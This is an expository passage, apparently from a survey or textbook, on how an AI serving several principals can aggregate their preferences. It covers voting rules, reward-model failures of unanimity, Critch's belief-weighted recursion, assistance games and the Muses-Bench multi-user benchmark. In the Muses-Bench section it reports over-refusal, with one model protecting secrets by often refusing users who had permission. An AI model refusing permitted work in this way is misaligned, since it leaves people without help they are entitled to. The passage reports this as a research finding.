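The Borda order can also differ from the order by average utility. Suppose P is worth 10, Q is worth 1 and R is worth 0 to each of the three, while Q is worth 2, R is worth 1 and P is worth 0 to each of the two. P's average is 6 and Q's is 1.4, but Borda ranks Q first. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring answers that are broadly acceptable over answers that some people love and others hate, a preference that a developer may not share. Many developers first replace the votes on each pair with the majority's verdict, which changes the voting rule from Borda to Copeland's.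 Copeland's rule counts majority wins and would put P first.

### Who counts for more in the pool

Averaging utility across a crowd also requires a common scale. In the standard model of noisy choice, that scale comes from how consistently people choose, so someone who answers consistently counts as caring more than someone who clicks carelessly, regardless of how strongly each of them feels.

Even on that scale, pooled fitting does not weight people equally. Aouad and colleagues found that when utilities are linear and the differences between the compared answers follow a bell curve, the fitted utility is proportional to a weighted average of individual utilities. Each person's weight is the average of p(1 − p) across pairs, where p is the chance that the person picks the first answer. A pair on which one person is split 60–40 and another 90–10 contributes 0.24 to the first person's average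 and 0.09 to the second's.

Aouad and colleagues' formula implies that as a person's utilities grow, their weight shrinks in proportion, so their influence levels off but does not vanish. This is milder than the paper's conclusion that the people with the strongest preferences end up being ignored. Among people who all have strong preferences, the result is close to equal variance, so the developers have adopted one of the normalization methods above without discussing it.

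### Rewards that contradict everyone

The Borda count at least respects unanimity, since an answer that everyone prefers to another gets a higher score. Real reward models can violate unanimity because they must also score answers that nobody has compared, which they do using a list of each answer's features. In the simplest case, the reward is linear, meaning a weighted sum of the features. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that a linear reward fitted with the usual loss function, or almost any other convex one, can rank one answer above another even when everyone prefers the second.

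A small example in Hollender and Kraiczy's *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) shows why. In a version for the dam, a reward model represents each plan by how much electricity and irrigation it adds to a baseline. Plan X adds 1 unit of electricity. Plan Y loses 0.1 units of electricity and adds 0.1 units of irrigation. Everyone values electricity at 0.5 per unit and irrigation at 1, so X is worth 0.5, Y is worth 0.05 and the baseline is worth 0.

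Suppose the squares of the two fitted weights must add up to 1, which keeps the rewards from growing without limit. The best fit to the three comparisons then puts about 1.00 on electricity and 0.06 on irrigation. Y gets a reward of −0.09, which puts it below the baseline even though everyone prefers Y to the baseline. Two of the three comparisons involve X, and both fit better with more weight on electricity. The third involves a tiny difference, so getting it wrong barely worsens the overall fit.

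When the preferences come from several people, disagreement can replace the limit on the weights. If some people prefer X to Y and others prefer Y to X, any large difference in reward between the two fits one side badly. The fitting procedure therefore keeps the rewards small and uses their limited range for the comparisons that most affect the loss.

Unanimity can still fail with more flexible models. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, with as few as three voters, and for small neural networks with limits on their parameters. Under suitable assumptions, a linear reward respects unanimity if the comparison data cover all directions in the feature space evenly and the differences all have the same size, but it may still go against consistent majorities. Ge and colleagues instead replace the loss with a voting rule based on Copeland's, restricted to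 rankings that a linear reward can produce and that respect unanimity. This rule respects both unanimity and consistent majorities if each person's own ranking fits a linear reward.

Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, drop that assumption. They add a separate correction to each answer's linear reward and compute the smallest total correction needed to satisfy every unanimous preference, along with the majority preferences that do not form a cycle. These corrections do not apply to new answers, so a second version of the method also penalizes mistakes in the linear part, the part developers can deploy. On a dataset of real people's preferences, this linear part violated only 16% fewer unanimous and majority preferences than the usual fit.

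The theorems show that a system can override its principals' unanimous preferences, but they give little indication of how often this happens. Unanimous preferences are rare in large groups but common among two or three principals. A system that overrides them loses the main guarantee that Harsanyi's rule was meant to provide.

### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues (2025) propose a fix that aims to recover average utility. They assume that people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, so that for everyone who likes an answer more than average, someone else likes it less by the same amount. The majority then always favours the answer with the higher average utility. Their sign estimator therefore selects the reward that matches the most individual choices. It counts all mistakes equally, whereas the usual loss penalizes confident mistakes more than narrow ones.

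They tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people, each built from a real person's answers to about 500 interview questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one answer to another across 43,834 pairs. The angle between the fitted utility and the true average, where 0° is perfect and 90° means no relation, fell from 63° with the usual method to 41°. The fitted reward disagreed with the true average on about 8% of pairs, down from 12–13%. The sign estimator also beat a more complicated method that sorts people into groups and fits a reward to each. The simulated people did not meet the symmetry assumption exactly, so the method tolerates some departure from it.

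The sign estimator still fails in the earlier example of many mild supporters and a minority of strong opponents. The answer wins most comparisons, so the estimator approves it, just as the usual method does. Aouad and colleagues acknowledge that no method can recover average utility from such comparisons in general. The sign estimator works when strong feelings are about equally common on both sides, which is not true when only a small minority has a lot to lose.

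### Averaging weights for heart transplants

Developers can avoid the hidden weights by fitting a separate utility function to each person and combining the functions openly. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) did this in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation with Human Values*, for the rules that decide which patient receives a donor heart in the United States. They asked people to choose between two results for the whole system rather than between two patients. One result might gain more life years than the other but provide fewer transplants for poor patients.

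Twenty-six people completed the survey, after about 40 comparisons each on average. The fitted linear utilities correctly predicted 76% of their answers to ten further questions. The average weights were as follows:

| Objective | Average weight | Standard deviation between people |
|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per heart | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Survival for a year on the waiting list | 0.28 | 0.20 |
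| Transplant within a year of listing | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplants for biologically disadvantaged patients | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Transplants for socio-economically disadvantaged patients | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Shorter distance for the heart to travel | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Before averaging, the researchers had to put everyone's weights on a common scale. They discuss making each person's six weights add up to 1 or making the squares of those weights add up to 1. The choice doesn't change any one person's preferences, but it does change the average. Suppose one person cares only about life years and another cares equally about all six objectives. Life years get 58% of the combined weight if each person's weights add up to 1, and 41% if the squares do. The researchers' description of their averaging method uses squares, which gives more influence to people who care about many things.

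They then trained an allocation policy on the combined utility and tested it in a simulation based on real records from April to December 2019. The policy achieved 95% of the utility that a planner with perfect foresight could have, compared with 66% for the current US rules. Life years gained per heart rose from 4.5 to 10.1, and the transplant rate for socio-economically disadvantaged patients rose from 59% to 66%, while hearts travelled about 120 miles further.

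These scores use the survey's own weights, so they measure how well the training worked, not whether the weights were right. A simple policy that gives each heart to the patient who would gain the most life years scored 92%, which suggests that most of the improvement depended little on the exact weights. The weights matter more for the disadvantaged patients, whose transplant rates were 3 to 5 percentage points higher under the trained policy than under the simple one. The weights came from a survey of members of academic communities, who were not chosen to represent the patients on the waiting list.

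## When principals hold different beliefs or discount rates

So far, North and South have wanted different things but agreed about the facts. If they also expect different weather, Harsanyi's premises generally contradict one another, and a designer has to give one up. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) keeps Pareto optimality, with each principal judging the AI's policy by its own beliefs. The weights then have to change as the AI observes the world.

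### A bet on the weather

Suppose a sensor in the mountains will signal a wet or a dry season before the AI chooses a plan. North gives a wet signal a probability of 0.9, and South gives it 0.3. To keep the example simple, the signal doesn't affect what the plans are worth. Plan A is still worth 10 to North and 0 to South, B is worth 0 and 10, and C is worth 6 to each.

With equal weights, the AI chooses C after either signal. If it instead chose A after a wet signal and B after a dry one, North would expect 0.9 × 10 = 9 and South would expect 0.7 × 10 = 7, so both would prefer that policy. It is in effect a bet on the sensor's signal, in which the winner gets their preferred choice for the dam.

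Every other fixed weighting also gives at least one country less than the bet does. If North's weight is outside the range from 0.4 to 0.6, one country gets nothing, whatever the signal is. At exactly 0.6, A and C tie and the AI could let the signal break the tie, but South would never expect more than 6. At 0.4, the same limit applies to North.

In Critch's example, Alice and Bob disagree about the colour of a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Each is 90% sure of winning a bet on the colour for the whole cake, so both value the bet at 27 and prefer it to sharing.

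### Critch's recursion

Critch's main theorem describes how a Pareto-optimal policy chooses each action. With North as principal 1 and South as principal 2, the AI maximizes

w₁ · P₁(o | do(a)) · E₁[U₁ | h, α] + w₂ · P₂(o | do(a)) · E₂[U₂ | h, α]

- w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights.
- h is the history so far, made up of the AI's observations o and its past actions a.
- P₁(o | do(a)) is the probability that North, before the AI started, gave to those observations if the AI took those actions. The "do" means that the actions themselves don't count as evidence about the world.
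- α is the choice the AI is considering for its next action, which may be random.
- E₁[U₁ | h, α] is the utility North expects from that choice and the AI's later ones, according to North's own beliefs after learning h.

The expected utilities depend on later choices, so the AI solves the last step first and works backwards.

Under this rule, the AI judges each principal's interests by that principal's own beliefs. Suppose plan C were worth 10 to South in a rainy summer and 2 in a dry one, and South put the chance of a rainy summer at 50% while North put it at 90%. The AI would score C at 6 for South, not at the 9.2 that North's forecast implies.

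The AI also multiplies each country's weight by the probability that the country had given to what the AI then observed. If the weights start out equal, the sensor changes them as follows:

| Signal | North | South | New weights | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 0.75 and 0.25 | A |
| Dry | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 | 0.125 and 0.875 | B |

The products come from evaluating policies before the signal arrives. Lotteries over whole policies again make the set of achievable results convex, even though the countries disagree about the odds, so a Pareto-optimal policy maximizes some weighted sum of the two expected utilities. Each country's expected utility is the sum of what it would get after each signal, multiplied by the probability it gives that signal. At equal weights, the part of the total that depends on the choice after a wet signal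 is 0.45 times North's utility plus 0.15 times South's. The weights on the whole policy stay fixed and only appear to shift when the AI decides what to do next.

The arithmetic is the same as in Bayes' rule, and Critch's proof uses this. Critch imagines a hidden coin that lands on North with probability w₁. If it does, the world works as North believes and only North's utility counts. Otherwise, the same is true of South. An AI that maximizes expected utility in this imaginary world follows the recursion, and its current weights are the probabilities it assigns to the coin's two sides. But the coin is only a device for the proof, and a country's good forecasts are not evidence that its goals are better.

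If both countries agree on the probability of every observation, each observation multiplies both weights by the same number. Their ratio never changes, as with Harsanyi's fixed weights. If South also gave a wet signal a probability of 0.9, for example, the weights would stay equal after either signal and the AI would choose plan C. South would not want the bet, which would be worth only 1 to it.

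*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) extends the result to any number of principals and applies it to contracts. A Pareto-optimal contract between parties who disagree about the facts will tend to contain hidden bets, even about facts, like the sensor's signal here, that would not otherwise matter to either party.

The shifts can become extreme when the AI observes many signals. Suppose 30 of 50 signals are wet, a rate halfway between the two forecasts, and neither country revises its forecast. North's weight then falls from 0.5 to about 0.003, because a dry signal reduces North's weight far more than a wet one reduces South's. If the countries learn from the signals, their predictions converge and the weights settle.

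### When agreement rests on a mistake

Both countries want the bet, but they can't both be right about the sensor. If the true probability of a wet signal is p, the bet is worth 10p to North and 10(1 − p) to South. North does better than under plan C only if p is above 0.6, and South only if p is below 0.4, so no value of p makes the bet better for both.

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, describes a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some dislike the old way of life and expect the bridge to destroy it. The others love the old way of life and expect the bridge to carry too little traffic to threaten it. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity and argues that it gives an outside observer no reason to build the bridge. He holds that a preference alone is not a reason, so the observer has to rely on people's reasons for their preferences,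 which conflict here.

He applies the argument even when everyone agrees on the facts but likes different consequences of the same plan. This goes too far for an AI with several principals. Both countries prefer plan C to an idle dam, North because it stores water in spring and South because it releases water in summer. If the AI had to discount agreements reached for different reasons, it could not rely on this one.

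The argument is more convincing when the disagreement is about facts. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes two gentlemen who agree to a duel because each is at least 85% sure of winning. It proposes that a group be required to respect shared preferences only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of the outcomes. If the group also maximizes expected utility, it must then use a weighted sum of its members' utilities and a weighted sum of their beliefs.

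With equal weights, the averaged probability of a wet signal is 0.6. The bet is then worth 6 to North and 4 to South, so the AI chooses plan C. After a wet signal, the AI would still give North's forecast a weight of 0.75 and South's 0.25, but it would keep weighting the countries' utilities equally. Accurate forecasts would give a country more say over the AI's predictions but not over its goals. However, both governments have to accept a policy they consider worse than the bet.

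*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes a milder test. A change passes if everyone prefers it given their own beliefs, and there is some single belief under which everyone would still prefer it. The bet on the sensor fails. An investor's deal to fund a start-up can pass, even if the founder puts the chance of success at 90% and the investor puts it at 30%, because both would want the deal at either figure. To apply the test, the AI needs to know the principals' utilities and which option they prefer, but not their exact beliefs.

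One defence of the bet is that the countries know each other's beliefs, have taken them into account and still disagree, as Critch and Russell assume of their principals. But governments that keep their data secret don't meet this condition, and Mongin shows how misleading opinions based on secret information can be. Two people each secretly draw a ball from an urn that holds mostly black balls and a few white ones. Both then say that the total number of white balls drawn is probably odd. An observer can work out that each must have drawn a white ball, so the total is two, which is even. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation*, point out that hidden information also undermines the restricted condition of Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, since people may agree on a probability only because each lacks what the others know. An AI should therefore have its principals exchange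 evidence before it settles any bets for them.

Duffie (2014), in *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading*, asks why society should stop two investors from knowingly betting on a difference in beliefs if nobody else is harmed. *Regulation based on differences in beliefs* argues that bans on such bets are also hard to make consistent. It proves that a regulator must permit every trade if the regulator permits all trades between people with identical beliefs and meets two conditions on how it treats unrelated trades separately and together.

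These replies are weaker for the dam than for a financial market. Farmers in South would lose their water after a wet signal, whether or not they agreed with their government's forecast. The AI may also know more than either government. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, objects that settling bets is then a poor outcome for the group. If the AI has good evidence that the probability of a wet signal is 0.5, it expects the bet to bring each country 5, while plan C would bring each 6. If it followed the recursion, it would choose a policy that it expects to be worse for both.

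### Would the losing country keep to the deal?

After a wet signal, South gets nothing, although the AI could still switch to plan C and give it 6. Critch and Russell warn that these arrangements help only if the principals are still willing to uphold them after the bets are settled.

*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) tested how a losing principal would see its prospects. In the experiment, an AI crosses a simulated frozen lake for two principals. The optimist wants it to reach goal 1 and believes every move succeeds. The pessimist wants it to reach goal 2 and believes moves fail 20% of the time.

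On a lake where every move succeeded, the AI first headed for goal 2. After eight successes in a row, which the pessimist would have given a probability of 17%, it turned towards goal 1. The pessimist's expected reward, estimated at each step from 100 simulated runs, stayed high until the AI turned and then fell sharply. On a slippery lake, the first move failed. The optimist had thought this impossible, so the optimist's weight dropped to zero permanently. Because the principals could not quit, the experiment shows when they would be tempted to leave but not whether they would.

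A reviewer of the paper doubted that people would accept such a deal, since they often prefer a fairer arrangement to a Pareto-optimal one that is unfair to them. Critch also lists as a limitation that the recursion does not account for what each principal could get by refusing the deal.

A smaller bet may solve this problem. Suppose either country could get 3 by leaving the agreement. After a wet signal, the AI could run plan A for half the season and plan C for the other half. If this split is worth the average of the two plans, North gets 8 and South gets 3. After a dry signal, the AI could do the same with plans B and C. At the outset, North would expect 7.5 and South 6.5, which is less than the full bet offers but more than plan C. The loser would gain nothing by leaving.

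### Different discount rates

Principals may also differ in how much they care about the future. Suppose the countries agree on the facts and the AI runs the dam for two years, weighting their utilities equally. North values next year's utility at 0.5 of this year's, and South values it at 0.9.

For this year, plan C is best. For next year, discounted to the present, plan A scores 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = 2.5, plan B scores 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 = 4.5, and plan C scores 0.5 × (0.5 × 6 + 0.9 × 6) = 4.2. The AI should therefore plan on C this year and B next year, because South cares more about next year than North does. But when next year comes, an AI that still uses equal weights will choose C again instead of switching to B as it had planned.

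Pitis gives an example in which this inconsistency harms the agent. An agent values play mostly in the present but values work almost as much tomorrow as today. Playing once and then working forever is worth 3.2, working forever is worth 3, and playing forever is worth 1. Each day, the agent decides to play once more and start work tomorrow, so it plays forever, which is the worst of the three options.

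He proves that no reward based only on the current state and action avoids the problem in general if the AI must follow expected utility, respect Pareto indifference and stick to its plans. The AI's preference between two options has to fade over time at South's discount rate when only South cares which is chosen, and at North's rate when only North cares. The AI can meet both requirements only if the two rates are equal.

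Multiplying each principal's weight by that principal's discount factor at every step fixes this. In the second year, the weights become proportional to 0.25 and 0.45, which normalize to about 0.36 and 0.64, and the AI chooses plan B as it originally intended. The combined reward now depends on history, but the AI needs to store only one extra number per principal.

This gives the most patient principal increasing influence. After five years, North's weight would be about 0.05. The shift in weights also ties later governments to the preferences of the one that signed the agreement. As a compromise, Pitis suggests moving the weights partway back towards the current generation's starting weights at each step. In a version of the work-and-play example where the agent's tastes change over time, keeping 90% of the inherited weights at each step preserved 97% of the value available to the original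 decision-maker, and the agent still ended up following its newer tastes.

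## The assistance game with several humans

In the examples so far, the designer already had numbers for what each country wants. A real AI has to learn them, and in the assistance game it does this by watching what people do. Most research on the game concerns a single human, and some of the main results fail when there are two.

### One human and one AI

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets out the basic game. Like any Markov decision process, it has states, actions, transition probabilities and a discount factor, but both a human and an AI act in it. A parameter θ describes the human's preferences. The human knows θ, while the AI starts with only a probability for each possible value. Both players receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, both players' actions and θ. The AI sees what the human does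 but not the reward.

The AI's goal is always to maximize the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be. It does not adopt the human's preferences as its own, so an AI that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn to bring that person coffee rather than seek coffee for itself.

Because the human and the AI share a reward, both gain when the human teaches and the AI learns. In an example from the paper, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and an AI then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, a person working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But an AI that sees two staples will make 90 more, worth 45.9. If it sees one of each, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. By making one of each, the person gives up 0.02 at first and gains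 4.1 from what the AI makes. In the best pair of strategies, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

So an AI that takes every action at face value misreads a person who is trying to teach it. It can also fail to learn what the person wants. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a robot that helps someone build one of two block structures. Two blocks are already stacked. The next block has to go at the side for the first structure, but can go at the side or on top for the second. The robot starts with a 20% probability that the person wants the first structure. The person does want it, and puts a block at the side. A person who wanted the second structure would have done the same half the time, so the robot's estimate rises to only 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × ½), or 33%. The robot then completes the wrong structure, and the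 person could not have prevented this.

A robot that expects to be taught instead concludes from the block at the side that the person wants the first structure, because someone who wanted the second would have made that clear by building upwards. This reasoning relies on the person wanting the robot to understand them.

### Adding more humans

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already suggested extending the game to a group with competing objectives. In July 2020, Fickinger and colleagues did so in the multi-principal assistance game (MPAG). It has N humans, each with a private reward function, and a social welfare function W that combines these into one objective:

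R = W(R₁, R₂, …, R_N)

The AI maximizes R while uncertain about all N rewards. W, the function that combines those rewards into R, can be the minimum but is usually the sum. The version that Fickinger and colleagues published in December 2020 uses the sum for all its main results. Summing the rewards is Harsanyi's rule with equal weights if the rewards are utilities on a common scale.

With one human, anything that improves the AI's score also helps the human, but this isn't always true with two. At equal weights, the AI scores plan C at 12 and plan A at 10, while North scores them at 6 and 10. North would be better off if the AI misjudged the countries' preferences and chose plan A. The game is no longer fully cooperative, and the AI can't assume that North is trying to inform it. Fickinger and colleagues connect this problem to Gibbard's theorem on the manipulation of voting rules, which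 the next section covers. Several difficulties remain even if every principal is honest.

### Learning from several demonstrators

Fickinger and colleagues mostly study a special case, multi-principal apprenticeship learning, in which the humans act first and the AI afterwards. For the dam, it would work like this:

1. An operator from each country runs the dam for a while, and the AI records the states and actions.
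2. For each country separately, the AI looks for a reward function that would make the recorded behaviour optimal, or close to it. This is inverse reinforcement learning.
3. The welfare function combines the inferred rewards into one.
4. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trains a policy on the combined reward.

Harsanyi's sum comes in at step 3. If W is a sum, step 4 is linear scalarization, so the assistance game differs from a weighted-sum reward design only in where the rewards come from.

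Demonstrations rarely identify a single reward function, so step 2 may instead produce a probability for each candidate. Fickinger and colleagues prove that the AI should then train on the expected value of the combined reward. For a sum, the AI needs only its average estimate of each country's reward, because the expected sum is the sum of the expected rewards. The minimum is harder, because the AI has to find the smaller reward under each possible pair of reward functions before it averages. Averaging first can give a different result, as it did for lotteries over plans.

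The July definition also combines the rewards state by state, while the December one combines the principals' totals over a whole trajectory. The two agree for a sum but can differ for the minimum, as in the two-season example, so a designer who wants max-min has to choose between them.

Whichever rule the designer picks, the demonstrations do not determine the weights, the list of principals, or a common scale for comparing the principals' utilities. Inverse reinforcement learning often takes a scale from the standard model of noisy choice, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(βu), where u is the option's utility and β measures how reliably the person chooses well. The data determine only the product βu, so the designer has to guess β.

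A wrong guess about β can change the decision. Suppose the AI assumes β = 0.5 for both operators. This is correct for South's operator, but North's is more careful and has β = 1. When choosing between plans A and C, North's operator picks A about 98% of the time. With the true utilities and β = 0.5, the AI would expect 88%, so it concludes that North's utilities are 20, 0 and 12 instead of 10, 0 and 6. Plan A now has a total of 20 and plan C has 18, so the AI chooses A. North gets its first choice because its operator is more careful than the AI assumed.

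Fitting one reward to everybody's behaviour, instead of inferring each person's reward separately, loses the differences between people. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) tested this with sparse and noisy preference data from many users. A single pooled reward model produced lower social welfare than separate models for groups of like-minded users. Grouping helps most where a robot can behave differently for each group. The dam can follow only one plan at a time, so someone still has to combine the groups' rewards.

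### Why a favourite is not enough

A skilled demonstrator shows the AI what they like best and little else. Fickinger and colleagues give an example with two humans and three actions:

| Action | Utility for the first human | Utility for the second human | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Middle | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Right | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The middle action has the highest sum, but neither human demonstrates it, because the first always goes left and the second always goes right.

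The dam has the same structure, with plan C in the middle. North's operator demonstrates plan A and South's demonstrates plan B. During the drought, when C is worth only 4 to each country and no longer has the highest sum, both operators still demonstrate the same plans. The AI therefore sees identical demonstrations in two situations where different plans are best, and no method of inference can tell the situations apart.

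The AI learns about the humans' second choices from their mistakes, so it learns less when the humans are better at getting what they want. In the standard model with β = 5, the first human goes left about 71% of the time, picks the middle 26% of the time and goes right 4% of the time. From these frequencies, an AI that knows β can work out that the middle is worth 0.2 less than left. With β = 50, the human picks the middle about once in 22,000 tries, so the AI will probably never see it happen.

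Asking each human for a full ranking would help, and Fickinger and colleagues propose a mechanism that collects rankings through repeated choices. But rankings are not enough to find the highest sum. If the first human valued left at 0.9 and the middle at 0.1, and the second human's values changed in the same way, the rankings would stay the same but the middle's sum would fall from 0.8 to 0.2. The AI needs to know how much the humans prefer one action to another. It could learn this by offering them gambles like the one that set North's utility for plan C, but it would seldom see them make such choices in their ordinary work.

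### Regret with one human and with several

Researchers use bandit problems, named after slot machines, to measure how much this missing information reduces reward. In each round, someone pulls one of several levers, each with its own average reward. Regret is the total reward lost by not pulling the best lever every time.

In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) studied a single human who suggests a lever in each round and an AI that then decides which one to pull. If the human knows what they like and suggests the best lever more often than any other, the AI can keep its total expected regret below a fixed limit, however long it runs, by pulling the lever with the most suggestions so far. With two levers and a human who suggests the better one 60% of the time, the limit is about 50 wrong pulls. In general, the regret of an agent that has to discover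 the rewards by itself keeps growing with the logarithm of time.

The result depends on the human knowing their own preferences. Chan and colleagues show that if the human is still learning and always suggests the lever that has given the best rewards so far, the same method can get stuck on the wrong lever permanently. They also found that a person who does badly alone can be easy to assist. Suppose each pull gives a reward of 0 or 1, and the person stays with a lever after a 1 and switches after a 0. This person keeps abandoning good levers, but the AI can infer the last reward from each choice. It can then do as well as the best possible learner that sees the rewards directly.

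Fickinger and colleagues study a similar problem with several humans. Each human knows exactly how much utility they get from each lever, and each human's utilities add up to 1. In every round, the AI either pulls a lever itself or lets one of the humans pull. The AI sees which lever the human chooses but not how much utility anyone gets from it. Regret is now calculated from the humans' average utility. The AI first lets the humans pull for a while and then commits to one lever.

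With one human who never makes mistakes, regret is zero, because the human's first pull reveals the best lever and itself adds no regret. Fickinger and colleagues prove that, for some utilities, regret with several such humans grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

The three actions above show why. As levers, they have average utilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. If the AI commits to left or right, it loses 0.1 per round compared with the middle lever, or 100 over 1,000 rounds. Choosing the middle lever whenever two humans disagree can be worse, because two humans who care only about their favourites, with utilities of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), would behave exactly like the first pair, and for them the middle lever loses 0.5 per round. The AI can limit the loss to about 0.083 per round in both cases by pulling the middle lever one time in six. This is the best guarantee for these two cases,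 but the losses still grow with time. More observation does not help, because the humans' later pulls add no information to their first ones.

This is a worst case. If all the humans have the same favourite lever, that lever also has the highest average, and the AI loses nothing. The difficulty arises when the humans disagree and a compromise might be best, which is when they most need a welfare function.

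### How far the one-human game has come

For years, researchers solved assistance games only in small worlds with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The AI helps a person build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, but can't see the blueprint the person is following. Both players gain a point for every correct change to a block and lose a point for every wrong one.

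The standard algorithm, PPO, learned to do almost nothing, apparently because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from acting on it. A neural network predicts which block belongs at each location and what the person will do next. The AI then uses these predictions to simulate sequences of actions and choose a good one.

Working with a simulated person, the AI built about 26% of the house and reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179. In a study, real players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an AI trained to imitate a human assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. The AI also learned from corrections, removing similar misplaced blocks after a player broke one or two.

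Training required a realistic model of how people build. Laidlaw and colleagues based theirs on 18 recorded sessions with five people, combined with a planning algorithm. With several principals, a designer would need such a model for each person, including how they respond to the others. The designer would also need a common scale for comparing their preferences. Minecraft provides one because a block is worth one point to anybody, but most preferences have no such unit.

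Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way, though they have not yet tried it. Chat messages would be the actions, a hidden description of the user's task would be the goal, and a second language model would assess whether the conversation had achieved that goal. The assistant would then have an incentive to ask questions when a request is unclear.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning methods with guarantees for a repeated version of the game. The human's preference may change from round to round. In each round, the human acts, the AI responds, and both receive the same reward, which the AI can see in this version. At the start, they have no shared understanding of what the human's actions mean, so they have to develop one.

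The benchmark is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. Over T rounds, the shortfall from this benchmark grows no faster than about T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If the human and the AI agree on a code beforehand, this bound improves to about √T. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, and most researchers believe they are not.

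The proof treats the AI's policy as a menu that pairs each possible human action with one AI response, and the human picks the pair with the highest reward. Adding a pair to a long menu helps less than adding it to a short one, and known methods can optimize anything with such diminishing returns. The argument fails with two countries, because North would pick the pair that is best for North, not the one with the highest sum. Like AssistanceZero, these algorithms are for one human whose reward the AI shares.

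### Language models with several users

Developers already use language models as shared assistants for teams. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested how well the models cope. Their benchmark, Muses-Bench, came out in April 2026, and an updated version covers 26 models. They describe the task as choosing an action a that maximizes

w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + w_N U_N(a)

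among the actions that the rules allow. Each U is one user's utility, and someone outside the model sets the weights. The benchmark has three tasks:

- **Instructions.** Users of different rank send requests, some of which conflict. The model has to accept the right ones, with higher rank taking priority, and then carry them out.
- **Access control.** The model guards confidential information, such as a salary database. It should answer authorized users and refuse everyone else, including people who pressure it or falsely claim permission.
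- **Meetings.** The model asks people when they are free and looks for a time that suits everyone who has to attend.

The table shows scores out of 100 for four of the strongest models and for the weakest.

| Model | Choosing requests | Carrying them out | Protecting secrets | Helping authorized users | Scheduling meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
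| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 |

A model can score high on secrecy by refusing too much. GPT-5.6 Sol leaked almost nothing but often failed to help people who had permission.

Nearly all the models followed instructions less accurately when users conflicted. Accuracy fell from 94.2% to 91.2% for GLM-5.3, from 94.2% to 86.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 86% to 62% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. To find out why, Yang and colleagues gave four models the same conflict cases but removed every request except a top-ranking user's. Accuracy rose by 11 points for Qwen3-30B and 6 for GPT-4o mini, barely changed for GPT-5.2, and fell by 7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Rival requests therefore explain the errors of some models but not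 of others.

The evidence is clearer for meetings. When a single organizer spoke for all the participants, with the same calendars and constraints, all four models' success rates rose by 15 to 32 points. Much of the difficulty seems to come from keeping track of separate people.

Although the formula looks like Harsanyi's, Muses-Bench tests whether models follow given priority rules, not whether they can aggregate preferences, as Yang and colleagues point out. The models don't have to infer anyone's utility function or decide how much weight each person deserves. The meeting task weights participants equally, but in the instruction task, a senior user's request overrides any number of conflicting requests from junior users, however much the junior users care. In a version for the dam, the model would be told that North outranks South, and plan A would be marked as the correct answer, so a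 model could get a perfect score without considering plan C.

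## How principals gain by misreporting their preferences

The methods described so far treat what principals say and do as accurate evidence of their preferences. But each principal wants the AI to choose the option that is best for them, which is often not the one with the highest weighted sum. A false report can bring the AI's choice closer to what the principal wants.

### Three countries and a reservoir

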